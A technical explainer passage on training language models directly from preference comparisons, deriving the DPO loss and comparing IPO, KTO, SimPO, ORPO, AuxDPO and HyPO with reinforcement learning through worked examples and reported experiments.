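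The penalty can also stabilise large training runs. To save time, some machines in these runs generate responses while others update the policy, so the samples can be several updates old. Shah's team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on Countdown, a number puzzle. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a penalty with a β of only 0.005 stabilised it, with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. With samples this old, none of the four combinations gives an unbiased gradient.

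## Training directly on comparisons without a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback first fits a reward to the comparisons and then searches for the policy that does best under it. The search needs a lot of compute and memory because the policy has to keep generating new responses and several large networks must be loaded at once. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) merges the two steps. It uses the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, which relates each reward to its optimal policy, to rewrite the loss for fitting a reward as a loss for fitting the policy. DPO can then train on a fixed set of comparisons, much as instruction tuning trains on a fixed set of answers.

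### Deriving the DPO loss

For a reward $r$, the KL-regularised optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can calculate it for a real language model. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. When we subtract one reward from the other, $Z(x)$ cancels:

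$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

We can check this on responses A, B and C, whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, $\log Z$ is 0.77:

| Response | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio | Log-ratio plus $\log Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.28 | −0.77 | 0 |
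| B | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.34 | 1.23 | 2 |

The log-ratios of C and A differ by 2, which equals their reward gap. Someone who knew only the two policies could work out that people choose C over A 88% of the time.

In training, the optimal policy is unknown, so Rafailov and colleagues put the policy being trained, $\pi$, in its place and choose its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss is

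$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where the average is over the preference dataset. This is the reward-model loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the implicit reward, in place of the reward model's score. The same substitution works for rankings under the Plackett-Luce model.

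Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution doesn't limit which preferences the method can express. Comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant, and the implicit reward uses the constant that makes $Z(x) = 1$. In the example, the implicit rewards are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23 instead of 0, 1 and 2.

The coefficient β still controls how far the policy moves. At β = 0.5, the implicit rewards of the policy in the table would be half as far apart, which would imply that people choose C over A 73% of the time. To match the true rate of 88%, the log-ratios of C and A would have to differ by 4. The policy that meets this condition gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, which is the same optimum we found earlier for β = 0.5.

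### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(y_r) - \hat r(y_c)\big)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r)\big],$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Imitating preferred responses has no equivalent of the second part. The factor in front is the probability that the policy, read as a reward model, gives to the wrong choice. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model's text can degenerate.

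At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5. Suppose training at β = 1 has raised C's implicit reward 2 above A's. Records in which C won now have a weight of 0.12, and those in which A won have a weight of 0.88. Since C wins 88% of the time, the two kinds of record balance out and the gap stays at 2. If C won every time, the gap would keep growing.

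The loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely.

### Where the reward and the penalty have gone

DPO starts from an objective with a reward term and a divergence penalty, but neither term appears in its final loss. The log-ratio replaces the reward, and the penalty affects the loss only through the formula that converts a log-ratio into a reward. Developers therefore don't have to sample from the policy to measure the KL divergence. They need only two models in memory, the policy and the reference model, and they can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once in advance because that model never changes.

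The guarantee that DPO solves the original problem applies at the minimum of its loss. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, extend Rafailov's result to cases where people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The best policy under DPO is still the KL-regularised optimum for the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward, as long as that reward is finite. The guarantee has little bearing on the policy before training reaches the minimum. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* makes this point by contrasting DPO with PPO, where the KL penalty acts on every update.

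When annotators all prefer the same response in a pair, the best-fitting difference in reward between the two responses is infinite. Azar and colleagues think that reinforcement learning with a separate reward model works better on such pairs than DPO, partly because the reward model doesn't fit the labels fully, which keeps the difference finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses that protection.

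### Azar and colleagues' general objective

Azar and colleagues wanted an objective that works with preference probabilities and doesn't first convert them into rewards. They draw one response $y$ from the policy and another, $y'$, from the distribution μ that produced the dataset, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(\Pr(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

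Ψ is any function that never decreases. They call the family ΨPO and write τ where β stands here.

If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the objective has the same optimum as DPO and as reinforcement learning on the reward. This is because the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$ equal $r(y) - r(y')$, and averaging over $y'$ leaves $r(y)$ minus a constant.

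Log-odds are a problem because they have no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. A response that always wins has infinite log-odds against the loser, and no penalty coefficient can offset an infinite reward. Even if only 80% of people would choose a response, a handful of labels can easily all favour it, and the optimal model for those labels never gives the other response.

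Azar and colleagues fix this by setting $\Psi(q) = q$. The reward for a response is then its probability of being preferred to a response drawn from the data, so it cannot exceed 1. They call this method identity preference optimisation (IPO).

If the dataset's responses come from the reference model, A, B and C win 39%, 62% and 80% of the time (counting a comparison of a response with itself as half a win). At β = 1, the IPO optimum gives them probabilities of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13, barely different from the reference model's. At β = 0.1, it gives them 0.07, 0.31 and 0.63, while the ordinary optimum would give C more than 0.999. A value of β that suits DPO can therefore keep IPO far too close to the reference model. The win rates also depend on which responses are compared, so changing the responses in the dataset changes the target even if preferences stay the same.

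### How IPO reaches a finite target

Let $h(y, y')$ be the log-ratio of $y$ minus the log-ratio of $y'$. At the IPO optimum, $h(y, y')$ equals the win rate of $y$ minus the win rate of $y'$, divided by β. Nobody observes the win rates, but Azar and colleagues prove that regressing $h(y, y')$ on individual labels leads to the same policy.

Each comparison enters the regression twice. With the chosen response first, the label is 1 and the target for the gap is $1/\beta$. With the rejected response first, the label is 0 and the target is 0. The gap can't be both, and the squared error is smallest halfway between them. Up to a constant factor, the loss is therefore

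$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(y_c, y_r) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

Suppose a dataset contains nothing but repeated comparisons of one pair. At β = 1, the two losses settle on these gaps:

| Share choosing the favoured response | Gap under DPO | Gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no finite value | 0.50 |

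Halving β doubles every finite entry. If the reference model is equally likely to produce either response and everyone prefers the same one, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO pushes that probability towards 100% at any β.

Azar and colleagues confirmed this with small simulations. In one, where a dataset ranked three responses by comparing each pair once, DPO learned to give only the top response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. They left tests on language models to later work. The table also shows the drawbacks of the bounded target. IPO hardly distinguishes a preference shared by 99% of people from a unanimous one, and with single labels, its target gap is the same whether the chosen response was slightly or vastly better.

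### A family of losses on the same gap

The loss can use other functions of the gap $h$ besides the logistic one. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats fitting a reward to comparisons as a yes-or-no classification problem, for which statisticians have developed many convex losses. The policy's loss is the average of $f(\beta h)$ over the dataset, where $f$ is one of these losses. The logistic function $f(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$ gives DPO, $f(z) = (z-1)^2$ gives IPO, and the hinge $f(z) = \max(0, 1-z)$ gives the comparison term of SLiC, which also has a likelihood term. For any such $f$, the best policy is the KL-regularised optimum for the reward that minimises the same loss.

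This family differs from ΨPO, although *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives it that name. Azar and colleagues apply Ψ to a probability, in an objective to maximise that also includes an explicit KL penalty. Tang and colleagues apply $f$ to a gap between log-ratios, and $f$ is the entire loss to minimise. The logistic and hinge losses could not serve as Ψ, because Ψ must never decrease as its input rises and both losses sometimes do. IPO belongs to both families, with $\Psi(q) = q$ in ΨPO and a squared $f$ in the other. Its target gap is $1/(2\beta)$ for Azar and colleagues but $1/\beta$ for Tang and colleagues, so a developer who copies β from one convention into the other gets a target gap that is wrong by a factor of two.

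The functions differ most in what they do to a gap that is already wide. The table gives the strength with which each loss pushes the gap wider, in Tang and colleagues' scaling. A negative number pushes it back:

| Scaled gap $\beta h$ | DPO | SLiC's hinge | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0 | −8 |

DPO keeps widening the gap at a diminishing rate, the hinge stops, and IPO reverses.

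Near the reference model, all the smooth losses resemble IPO. For small gaps $h$, DPO's loss is approximately $0.69 - 0.5\,\beta h + 0.125\,\beta^2 h^2$. The middle term favours wider gaps, and the last term penalises them. The last term is the closest thing in the loss to a divergence penalty. Relative to the middle term, it is half as strong in DPO as in IPO at the same β.

Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the true KL divergence also comes from a squared log-ratio, the quantity used in the K2 estimator. But the KL divergence averages it over the policy's own responses, while a direct loss averages it over pairs in the dataset. The two penalties are closely related at the start of training but can become less so as the policy changes. In their experiments with a summarisation dataset, the penalty computed on the dataset tracked the KL divergence fairly well when β was large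 and poorly when β was small.

The losses reached similar peak quality, as judged by an 11-billion-parameter preference model, at similar divergences. The squared losses peaked at a β of about 1 and most of the others nearer 10, roughly as expected from their different strengths. These tests covered only summarisation, but they suggest that some reported advantages of one loss over another come from differences in how well researchers tuned β.

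### KTO: one response at a time

DPO and IPO need pairs of answers, but users of a deployed assistant mostly give a thumbs up or down to a single answer. These ratings are cheaper to collect, and *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss that uses them. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point and feel losses more strongly.

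Let $s(y)$ be the log-ratio of a response. KTO's reference point is $z = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. The loss for a single response is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(s(y) - z)\big)\big] &\quad \text{if the label is "desirable",}\\
\lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z - s(y))\big)\big] &\quad \text{if the label is "undesirable".}
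\end{aligned}
$$

A desirable response should have a log-ratio above the policy's average, and an undesirable one should have a log-ratio below it. The policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 has an average log-ratio of 0.24. C's log-ratio is 1.10, which is 0.86 above the average, and A's is −0.69, which is 0.93 below it. If people approve of C and disapprove of A, the losses are 0.30 for C and 0.28 for A when β and both weights equal 1.

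The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let developers correct for imbalanced data, such as when complaints far outnumber compliments. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. When they split pairs from ordinary preference datasets into separate good and bad responses, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. When the pretrained model was good enough, they could also skip instruction tuning.

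KTO keeps the reference model but doesn't need a second response, so it loses the direct comparison. If two answers are both good but one is clearly better, both get a thumbs up and the difference is lost. KTO's gradient is also much smaller than DPO's when the policy is far from matching the label. At a scaled distance of 5 on the wrong side of the reference point, KTO's loss has a slope of only 0.007, compared with 0.993 for DPO on an equally misranked pair. The smaller slope protects the policy from mislabelled examples, but it may also cause training to neglect correct labels that are hard for the policy to fit.

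Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single loss is best everywhere and that much depends on the assumptions built into each one. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, they trained models with a version of PPO that used only rewards of +1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones, all from a fixed dataset. It did as well as DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter one.

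### SimPO: dropping the reference model

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) objects that DPO's implicit reward depends on the reference model's probabilities, whereas a model generates text using only its own. In the running example, a policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C has an implicit reward for C that is 0.88 higher than for A at β = 1, yet it answers A two and a half times as often as C. In the paper's DPO runs, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half the training pairs.

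They replace the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and require the preferred response to win by a margin γ:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

The average matters because every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 50-token response has a total of −35 and a 100-token response has a total of −69, but both average −0.69 per token. Meng and colleagues found that without dividing by length, the model drifted towards longer and worse answers, because training had to inflate the probabilities of long preferred responses to make up for their length.

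The SimPO paper recommends values of β between 2 and 2.5 and of γ between 0.5 and 1.5. At β = 2 and γ = 1, a pair meets the margin when the geometric mean of the token probabilities is about 1.65 times as high for the preferred response as for the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens past the margin, so a pair on which all annotators agree still has no finite optimum.

SimPO needs the same comparisons as DPO but no reference model. For a 70-billion-parameter policy, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saved at 70 to 140 gigabytes. However, SimPO loses DPO's connection to the KL-regularised optimum. β no longer controls the trade-off between reward and drift, and only the policy's starting point and the length of training tie it to the instruction-tuned model. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness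 of large models to limit drift, and they measured a low divergence. SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

### ORPO: one stage instead of two

*ORPO* removes both the reference model and the separate instruction-tuning stage. Let $p(y)$ be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, which is again a correction for length. As *RainbowPO* (2024) writes it, the loss is

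$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y_c) + \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y_c)}{1-p(y_c)} - \log \frac{p(y_r)}{1-p(y_r)}\right)\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary instruction-tuning loss on the preferred response. The second compares the odds of the two responses, and λ sets its weight.

Using odds instead of probabilities avoids pushing rejected responses down too hard, which would damage the model because it hasn't yet adapted to the task. Suppose $p(y_c)$ is 0.6 and we want a gap of 2 inside the logistic function. Then $p(y_r)$ would have to fall to 0.08 with a ratio of probabilities, but only to 0.17 with a ratio of odds.

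ORPO stabilises training with its instruction-tuning term, where other methods use a reference model. This term keeps the policy close to the preferred responses in the data rather than to an earlier version of the policy, so ORPO depends more than DPO on the quality of those responses. The comparison with plain imitation suggested that the preferred responses in UltraFeedback are often not worth imitating.

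### The losses side by side

In this table, $s$ is a response's log-ratio to the reference model, $a$ is its average log-probability per token, and $o$ is the log-odds of its geometric-mean probability. The subscripts $c$ and $r$ mark the chosen and rejected responses.

| Method | Data | Loss for one example | Quantity acting as the reward | What limits drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | $-\log \sigma(\beta(s_c - s_r))$ | $\beta s$ | Reference model, through β |
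| IPO | Pairs | $(s_c - s_r - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ | $\beta s$, representing a win rate | Reference model and a finite target gap |
| KTO | Single responses labelled good or bad | $\lambda_D[1 - \sigma(\beta(s - z))]$ or $\lambda_U[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - s))]$ | $\beta s$, relative to $\beta z$ | Reference model and a loss that flattens out |
| SimPO | Pairs | $-\log \sigma(\beta(a_c - a_r) - \gamma)$ | $\beta a$ | Nothing in the loss |
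| ORPO | Pairs with good preferred responses | $-a_c - \lambda \log \sigma(o_c - o_r)$ | $o$ | Likelihood of preferred responses |

None of these losses has a separate penalty term or requires sampling from the policy, except that KTO needs an estimate of the policy's average log-ratio. Other variants of DPO replace the reverse KL divergence with a different f-divergence, which changes how a log-ratio translates into a reward.

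### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They first trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Across 22 runs of several methods, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. People comparing the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither model had trained on, with a win rate of 36% compared with 26% for PPO.

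The PPO baselines were probably not very strong. On dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues couldn't find a setting in which an available PPO model beat the base model, so they compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling instead. The experiments showed that a simple loss on comparisons could compete with reinforcement learning at this scale, but not that it always would.

A year later, Meng and colleagues compared the newer losses on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

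| Method | Instruction-tuned by the researchers | Released instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |

SimPO's lead is large here, but these results come from its inventors, and the lead shrinks on other tests. On MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10, SimPO scored 6.0 and DPO 5.9 in the first setting. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions, a less well-known loss called CPO beat SimPO in the second setting, 22.6% to 21.0%. IPO scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in both settings, despite its better behaviour on unanimous labels. Perhaps runaway gaps matter less when training stops early, or IPO's squared loss suits real preference data less well. KTO also scored below DPO, contrary to what Ethayarajh and colleagues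 had found with other models and data.

### Direct losses in current open recipes

Open recipes have mostly used DPO or a close variant. Tülu 3 divides each log-ratio by the response's length, combining SimPO's length correction with DPO's reference model. Olmo 3 and Limite 1B also use DPO. All three recipes combine DPO with reinforcement learning, although Rafailov and colleagues presented it as a substitute.

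KTO has been used when each label applies to a single response. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual, citing KTO's tolerance of unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

Some recent research changes the preference pairs rather than the loss. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the standard DPO loss so that any improvement must come from the choice and proportion of training pairs. The experiments on sycophancy in Olmo 3 also showed how much the choice of pairs matters.

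## Where direct training and reinforcement learning come apart

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective that reinforcement learning optimises. The two methods share an optimum only under conditions that real training does not fully meet, although researchers often describe them as equivalent.

### When the two share an optimum

Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the dataset contains unlimited comparisons linking all possible responses, and the policy can represent any distribution. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then the KL-regularised optimum for the latent reward. Reinforcement learning reaches the same policy if its reward model has learned the correct differences in reward between responses and training runs to the optimum.

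DPO and reinforcement learning give different results when labels are scarce, because DPO lacks the protection that a separate reward model gives when every label for a pair agrees. They can also differ with unlimited labels if the policy is too restricted or the comparisons leave out responses the policy might give. A failure of the Bradley-Terry assumption doesn't by itself make them differ, because both then aim at the optimum for the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward.

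### A policy that cannot express the reward

A language model has billions of weights but vastly more possible responses, so training can't adjust each response's probability independently. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows the consequences in an example with a single adjustable number, θ, and three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The policy gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to 1, $e^{\theta}$ and $e^{-\theta}$. The reference model has θ = 0, so it finds all three equally likely. Any change that makes B more likely relative to A also makes C less likely relative to A.

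Measured from A, the implicit rewards are βθ for B and −βθ for C, but the true rewards are 1 and 2. No value of θ matches both. If almost all the comparisons are between B and A, the loss depends mainly on that pair, and training raises θ to widen the gap between them. With unlimited Bradley-Terry labels and β = 1, the results are:

| Training | θ | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
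| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between A and B, 5% for each other pair | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | −1.00 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1.42 |

In the second row, DPO makes the second-best response the most common one and lowers the expected reward. The table gives the exact minimum of the loss, so neither noise nor poor optimisation can explain this result. Changing only the mix of comparisons reverses the direction of training.

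Gopalan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Among the rewards that the policy can express, DPO selects the one that minimises

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n(y,y')\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y') \,\|\, p_\theta(y \succ y')\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons of a pair, $p^*$ is the true choice probability and $p_\theta$ is the one that the policy implies. If the policy can express the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the counts determine which errors DPO tolerates.

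Reinforcement learning avoids the problem in this example because its reward model doesn't depend on θ. The reward model can learn the rewards 0, 1 and 2 from any mix of comparisons that links the three responses. The policy is still limited, but training chooses θ to maximise the penalised reward. This assumes an accurate reward model. A reward model is also a finite network, and if it couldn't represent the true rewards, the number of comparisons would affect its errors in the same way.

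The remedy, AuxDPO, gives every response in the dataset an extra trainable number, δ. Its loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r) + \delta_c - \delta_r\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. A penalty keeps the average of $\delta(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ near zero. This average is the policy gradient that we would get at the reference model if δ were the reward. The extra numbers can therefore absorb only those parts of the reward that would not move the policy in reinforcement learning, at least near its starting point.

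In the example, the penalty requires B and C to have the same δ. If we set A's δ to zero, matching the true rewards requires βθ + δ = 1 and −βθ + δ = 2, so δ = 1.5 and βθ = −0.5. These values no longer depend on the mix of comparisons. AuxDPO and reinforcement learning give similar results when β is large, with θ = −0.050 and −0.053 respectively at β = 10. At β = 1, they give −0.5 and −1.0, because AuxDPO relies on an approximation around the reference model.

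Gopalan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. They trained it either on UltraFeedback or on pairs of right and wrong answers to other MMLU-Pro questions. DPOP in the table is a DPO variant designed to keep the preferred answers likely:

| Method | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro |
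|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO didn't lead in every experiment. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, IPO improved the ranking of right and wrong MMLU-Pro answers more than AuxDPO did. AuxDPO had a clear advantage over DPO when only the last layer or a small add-on was trainable, as we would expect if limited policies cause the problem. But the experiments didn't include reinforcement learning, so they don't show that AuxDPO brings a large model closer to the policy that reinforcement learning would find.

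### A reference model that disagrees with people

The KL-regularised optimum doesn't always favour the response that people prefer. Take only A and C, and let β = 2. The reference model is six times as likely to answer A as C. Reweighting by the reward multiplies C's odds by $e^{2/2} \approx 2.7$, so A remains 2.2 times as likely, although people choose C 88% of the time. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the condition for avoiding this as

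$$\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r)} > -\frac{r(y_c) - r(y_r)}{\beta}.$$

In the example, the left side is −1.79 and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. The paper claims that DPO and reinforcement learning have equivalent objectives if and only if the condition holds for every pair in the dataset.

The "only if" part of the proof has a gap. The proof starts from the KL-regularised optimum, makes the usually preferred response, C, slightly more likely relative to the other response, A, and shows that the DPO loss falls. It concludes that the optimum doesn't minimise the DPO loss. But this calculation includes only the records in which C won. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 12% of its comparisons with C, and the loss on those records rises.

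At the KL-regularised optimum, C's implicit reward is 2 higher than A's. Widening this gap to 3 lowers the loss on C's wins from 0.127 to 0.049 but raises the loss on A's wins from 2.13 to 3.05, so the average over all records rises from 0.365 to 0.406. For an unrestricted policy, the DPO loss is therefore lowest exactly at this optimum, even though the optimal policy makes A more likely than C.

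The proof also doesn't use the failed condition at this step. The same calculation would work at β = 1, where the condition holds and, by the other half of the theorem, the two objectives agree. According to an appendix to the paper, the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the reference model prefers, but DPO's optimum is at an infinite gap. The infinite gap is correct for a dataset in which the same response wins every time, but it is then caused by the unanimous labels, and a better reference model would not remove it.

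The concern about the reference model applies to both methods. A policy can reduce the DPO loss while still favouring the response that people like less, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning can also favour that response. Yang and colleagues estimate that 45.5% of the pairs in their dataset violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This rate depends on how they scaled the rewards. Their average reward gap was only 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry would mean that people chose almost at random. About a third of the pairs would still violate the condition if the gap were 1.6, as InstructGPT's agreement rate suggested, and the reference model's log-probability gaps were roughly normally distributed.

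Many of these violations may have little to do with quality. The difference in log-probability between the two responses had a standard deviation of 47, and a difference in length alone can produce a gap of that size.

To make the policy favour preferred responses, Yang and colleagues add γ times the average log-probability gap to the reinforcement learning objective. Their direct version, constrained preference optimisation, subtracts a margin inside the DPO loss:

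$$-\log \sigma\left(\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r) - \gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

For A and C at β = 2, the bracket is 11.7. A γ of about 0.14 would make the two responses equally likely, and a larger γ would favour C. The formula can't work as written for real text. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so the margin at the paper's γ of 0.25 would exceed $10^{29}$. The implementation presumably rescales the probabilities.

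On Arena-Hard, the method won 32.6% of comparisons, against 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO, though its 90% confidence interval overlaps with SimPO's. A more direct test started from reference models that Yang and colleagues had deliberately spoiled by training them on rejected answers from part of the data. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after preference training on the rest:

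| Share of data used to spoil the reference | DPO | Constrained method |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The method clearly helps when the reference model is poor, but it does so by changing the objective to give more weight to the labels and less to the reference model. This may be unwise when the labels are unreliable. It is also unclear why the method helps. With an ordinary reference model, only replacing negative reference gaps with zero gave a win rate of 23.9%, while the full method gave 34.0%. The margin must therefore do more than correct the reference model's wrong preferences.

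### Responses missing from the comparisons

The DPO loss depends only on responses in the dataset, so it can't directly limit the probability of any others. Suppose the comparisons cover A, B and C, and a fourth response, D, has a reference probability of one in a million. If we start from the optimal policy at β = 1, halve the probabilities of A, B and C, and give the remaining 50% to D, the ratios between the probabilities of A, B and C stay the same, so the DPO loss doesn't change. But the KL divergence from the reference model rises from 0.30 to about 6.4.

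Reinforcement learning would penalise this policy heavily, because half of the samples it draws from the policy would be D. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the KL-regularised optimum has a divergence of at most 2R/β. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 1, the limit is 2, which rules out the policy above whatever score D receives. But at β = 0.05, the limit is 40, which rules out very little.

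Song and colleagues express the difference in terms of coverage. Global coverage requires a limit $C$ on the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for every response and every policy that training might produce. Local coverage requires such a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. They show that if the learned reward has average squared error $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses, the trained policy's shortfall from the best objective value is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Here $C$ is the global constant for DPO and the local constant for reinforcement learning. The local constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller.

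They also show that DPO can fail badly without global coverage, even if its implicit reward is nearly right on every response the reference model gives. Suppose the reference model never gives D, and the implicit rewards of A, B and C are each 0.1 too low at β = 1. The squared error is only 0.01, but each of the three probabilities is about 10% too low. The missing probability must go to D, which makes the divergence from the reference model infinite.

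A real language model gives every string some probability, so the divergence stays finite. The argument also shows only that such policies can satisfy the accuracy condition, and Gopalan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether DPO would ever produce one. They add that global coverage isn't enough for DPO to succeed, since it fails in their example even though the reference model gives every response a probability of one third. The results are compatible because Song and colleagues assume that the implicit reward is accurate, and a limited policy may be unable to satisfy that assumption.

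Song and colleagues' remedy is hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It trains on the same comparisons as DPO, but also samples responses from the current policy and uses them to penalise the reverse KL. The samples need no labels and no reward model. On a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, the results were:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
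| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

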